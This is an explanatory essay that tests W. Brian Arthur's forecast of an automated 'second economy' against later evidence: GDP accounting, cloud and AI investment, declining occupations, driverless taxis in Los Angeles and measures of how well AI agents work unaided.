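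Adding such sums only to the second economy would also skew the comparison. Syverson points out that GDP has never included consumer surplus of any kind. People would pay far more than the market price for drinking water or antibiotics if they had to, so a fair comparison would credit the physical economy with that surplus too.

Korinek and McKelvey accept Syverson's conclusion about earlier digital services but doubt that it will hold for AI. Those services helped people do things, so their benefits were limited by the time people had to use them. AI may come to replace labor, which would remove that limit. Their argument concerns future mismeasurement, and they do not claim that AI distorts the headline figures much today.

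### Digital products and digital processes

Even with better prices and estimates of surplus, what statisticians count would not match what Arthur meant. The BEA's account is a list of products, whereas Arthur was describing processes inside every industry. For airport check-in, the account includes the kiosk if an American firm made it, the airline's telephone and cloud services, and the writing of the software, even by the airline's own programmers. The work the software does each day, however, is part of air transportation. If it lets the airline carry the same passengers with fewer clerks, the saving goes into profits or lower fares, and the national accounts don't identify it as digital. The same is true when a bank approves loans automatically.

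No official statistic measures these processes separately, and the tables behind GDP make it hard to create one. Highfill and colleagues note that the tables have separate categories for three types of powered woodworking saw blade but only one for engineering services, and none solely for AI. More detailed product categories would not be enough, because when a firm runs a process for itself, there is no sale to categorize.

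*Counting AI*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, notes that firms record much of their AI spending as an ordinary running cost, and that software companies often add AI features without changing the price. It suggests that if an insurer processes claims with its own AI model, statisticians should estimate the value of that service and record it as they would record legal advice from an outside firm.

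Extending this measure to every automated process, with or without AI, would come close to measuring the second economy. But someone would have to choose a price for each process. The second economy might be very large if processes were priced at the wages of the clerks who used to do the work, but it would be tiny if they were priced at the cost of a few seconds of computing.

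## What cloud computing, automation and machine learning show

No official statistic isolates automated processes, so the best remaining evidence concerns the machines that run them and the jobs that Arthur expected them to replace. Much of this evidence supports his account of what computers would come to do. It is less useful for judging the size of the economy they make up, because nearly all the figures are for what the machines cost.

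### The cost of the machines

The check-in kiosk in Arthur's example set off work on servers in many places. Firms now rent many of their servers from cloud providers, which own data centers and sell computing by the hour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy put the revenue of the three largest public clouds (Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's) at about $350 billion over four quarters, growing well over 20 percent a year. These three have about 65 percent of the world market, so the whole market was worth perhaps $540 billion. That is less than 2 percent of US GDP, even counting all worldwide sales as American output. This estimate excludes the data centers that companies such as Meta and Apple run for themselves.

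Electricity use has also grown fast. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4 percent of the country's consumption. But electricity is an even worse measure of economic size than revenue, because the same kilowatt-hour can be used to check in airline passengers or to generate pictures for amusement, and newer chips do more computing with it.

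Most of the recent building is for AI. Large technology companies invested $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025, much of it in data centers. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. Some commentators concluded that AI was keeping the economy going almost by itself.

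GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from demand. If an American company buys a $1 million server assembled in Mexico, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP does not change. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than a percentage point to annualized growth in the first quarter of 2025 before imports were subtracted, and almost 0.3 points afterward. They put the corrected contribution at 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They describe the average as around 20 percent of GDP growth, but their quarterly figures give a share closer to 15 percent.

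*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers the same nine months and also treats the investment boom as AI's first visible effect on GDP. The best source for the quarters since then is *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), a note by Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve Board staff. They add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computer equipment. Axios' *AI's hidden boost* (2026) reports their results. In the last quarter of 2025, the investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and only 0.14 after. In the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent, the investment added 0.73 points after subtracting imports.

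Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, a blog post on the same estimates, gives the investment's contribution as 0.63 percentage points of that quarter's 1.6 percent growth. The two accounts probably differ because the GDP figures changed between them. In both, the investment made up more than a third of growth. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, says technology investment accounted for half of the growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but his figure does not subtract imports.

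These contributions are large, but they don't show that the second economy has arrived, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent the same amount on data centers every year, the contribution would fall to zero, even though more and more machines were at work. The correction for imports is right for US GDP but irrelevant to Arthur's forecast, since a server from Mexico can run as many business processes as one from Texas.

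Investment measures the cost of building the second economy and doesn't directly measure the value of what it does. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, a modern rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building and cooling. Cloud providers quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, and running it costs about $0.2 million. So at list prices, and if customers use it all the time, a year's services are worth more than the rack cost to install. The three economists infer from this that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has.

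The rent customers pay for computing doesn't measure what they gain from it, which may be far more or, if the boom is a bubble, less. When a carmaker uses rented computing to run a production line, any saving is hidden in the car industry's figures, just as the kiosk's saving is hidden in the airline's.

The Federal Reserve estimate overstates the AI boom because it includes all software and some electrical equipment unrelated to AI. This matters less for Arthur's forecast, since the second economy also runs on ordinary software.

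### The vanishing jobs

Arthur said the United States had fewer paralegals, draftsmen, telephone operators, typists and bookkeepers than it used to. He thought their work had disappeared into the second economy and would not return.

Arthur was right about telephone operators and typists. Employment in both occupations fell by more than half between 2011 and 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey. Bookkeeping has declined much more slowly, and about 1.5 million Americans still did it in 2023. But he was wrong about paralegals, though he put them on the list again in 2017. Their number had already been rising for years when he first wrote, and it grew from roughly 250,000 in 2011 to about 350,000 in 2023.

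The difference is probably how much of each job software could do. A typist's job was close to a single task. A paralegal searches documents but also prepares filings, deals with clients and keeps cases organized, so faster searching leaves plenty of other work and may make it worthwhile to hire paralegals for more cases.

A shrinking occupation does not always mean that an automatic process has taken over its work. Typists became rare largely because managers and lawyers began typing their own letters on better machines. People still did the typing, whereas Arthur was describing processes that run without people. Telephone operators fit his account better, but automatic exchanges began replacing them long before 1990.

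Arthur claimed more broadly that the second economy had caused most of the downsizing since the mid-1990s, "dwarfing" the loss of jobs to India and China. He thought it helped explain why so many people were still out of work after the recession of 2008–09. This explanation has held up poorly. Arthur, Andreessen and Chokshi (2018) discussed it in the podcast *Network Effects, Origin Stories, and the Evolution of Tech*, on a day when US unemployment had dropped below 4 percent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen pointed out that if machines were displacing workers at an unprecedented rate, productivity should be growing fast, but it was growing slowly. He added that people keep finding new things to want, and other people find work supplying them.

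Arthur conceded that whole new categories of jobs would appear, but said they could come long after the old ones had gone. A year earlier, he had written that he was not convinced new jobs would replace the old ones, and had compared displaced workers to the horses that cars put out of work for good. He estimated that in Britain it took 30 to 60 years from the 1850s for workers to share properly in the new wealth. His revised position is easier to defend than the one in the essay, but much harder to test because it allows decades for the new jobs to appear.

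### Driverless cars in Los Angeles

The 2011 essay contains one concrete prediction for 2026, that a car taking Arthur through Los Angeles would likely be driverless and "in a conversation with the cars around it". In 2017 he added special lanes, road markers and signaling lights, all exchanging messages. In the later podcast, he imagined a convoy of 50 driverless cars that would outsource their intelligence to servers and receive instructions in return.

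The first half came true early. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in Los Angeles in November 2024. Each car drives using its own cameras, radar and laser sensors, and an onboard computer that recognizes other vehicles and predicts what they will do. It can't rely on messages from the traffic around it, because nearly all the other vehicles have human drivers and send it none. The cars do exchange data with the company, whose staff can advise when a car meets a confusing scene.

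Arthur foresaw the driverless car, but he expected its intelligence to emerge from a network, and engineers instead put most of it into the vehicle. The way rides are sold is closer to his forecast. A passenger orders a ride by phone, and software chooses the car, sets the price and takes the payment without a dispatcher or a cashier. The cars' safety, range and cost in one city are weak evidence of how much of the country's driving will be automated, and taxi rides are a tiny part of GDP.

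### From checking to judging

Waymo's cars depend on machine learning, which hardly figured in Arthur's 2011 essay. In it, he described servers that executed and checked tasks by following steps people had worked out in advance. He therefore thought that jobs needing human judgment, such as those of police, teachers and doctors, were safe. By 2017 he included radiologists among the workers that algorithms were replacing.

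In that second essay, Arthur divided the digital revolution into phases of about 20 years. Microchips brought fast calculation in the 1970s and 1980s. Networks connected the computers in the 1990s and 2000s, which is when he thought the second economy began. From about 2010, cheap sensors produced huge amounts of data, which engineers used to train algorithms. These algorithms learn associations from examples instead of following rules that someone has written out. They can learn, for example, that a pattern of pixels means a cat, or that a customer profile means "issue a $1.2 million mortgage".

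Arthur called the result external intelligence, meaning that the ability to sense a situation and act appropriately now lay in algorithms and machines rather than in workers' heads. He had used the same definition of intelligence for the bacterium, but his economic argument had changed. Firms could now draw on a library of ready-made abilities and combine them into new kinds of business. This argument does not depend on the size of the second economy. He had visited a company in China whose phone app lent money to people while they shopped. Its algorithms recognized the customer's voice, checked bank accounts, credit history and social media, and made an offer within seconds. The app automated the judgment of a loan officer, which goes beyond the clerk's paperwork that a kiosk handles.

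Arthur acknowledged that the algorithms of 2017 were narrow, and that one that could read lips could not recognize faces. Generative AI has since removed much of that limit. In an interview in *What Makes Us Human*, Arthur and Chen (2025) discussed systems that draft property contracts, design mechanical tools and write programs. Arthur compared their arrival to that of the printing press in Europe. He expected AI to automate part of the work of lawyers, architects and engineers, and thought people might end up working four hours a week. He was uneasy about what would give people satisfaction if machines did the designing and planning.

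His timetable in the interview is slower than his 2011 forecast. He said the full effects might take 10 to 15 years, or even 25 to 40, which would place them between 2035 and 2065. He still hoped to ride in a car without a steering wheel in his lifetime.

### What agents do without help

AI agents, which choose and carry out the steps of a task themselves, are the closest thing yet to the self-running processes Arthur described. Soto and colleagues track their progress with a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR records how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. As of mid-2026, that length had been doubling every several months.

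This is very fast progress in doing work unaided, but whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the job. A programmer can use an agent that fails half the time on the hardest tasks if it is quick to tell which attempts worked. An airline could not use a check-in system that failed that often. Arthur's second economy runs without people, so an agent whose work somebody has to check only partly belongs to it, however capable the agent is.

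Before an agent can take over a whole job, companies also have to connect it to their own records and systems, which is often expensive. They then have to pay for the computing each time it runs. Speeding up one task may achieve little if the delay is elsewhere, so a firm that writes code 10 percent faster will not necessarily sell 10 percent more software.

These obstacles help explain why surveys of AI use seem to conflict. According to Rubinton and Patro, 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. But Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told a Stanford conference that workplace adoption was quite low and very concentrated in technology, professional services and finance, according to SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute. Both can be true if many people use a chatbot now and then while few firms have rebuilt their operations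 around AI. Soto and colleagues note that use remains shallow even where it is widespread.

The industries most exposed to AI have faster productivity growth than the rest, but Soto and colleagues found that this pattern had been fairly steady over time. In an analysis that Axios summarized, Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, similarly found that the industries that use AI most were already ahead before the pandemic, and so before good language models existed. He attributed the recent rise in national productivity mainly to firms using their existing factories, servers and hotel rooms more fully, though he thought AI also contributed.

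If agents were already moving jobs into the second economy, the effect would probably show among young workers, since beginners often do the routine work that software takes over first. The evidence is mixed. Soto and colleagues cite early research suggesting that AI affects young people more through slower hiring than through layoffs. But Solis (2026), in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?*, relays a *Financial Times* report that, among nearly 22,000 American companies, those that invested most heavily in AI had increased their white-collar staff by 10.2 percent and their entry-level staff by 12 percent.

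That result does not rule out job losses from AI, because successful companies can afford both more software and more people, and they may be taking business from competitors that are cutting jobs. But the number of beginners rose at the firms building the most of the second economy, which counts against the claim that jobs simply vanish into it.
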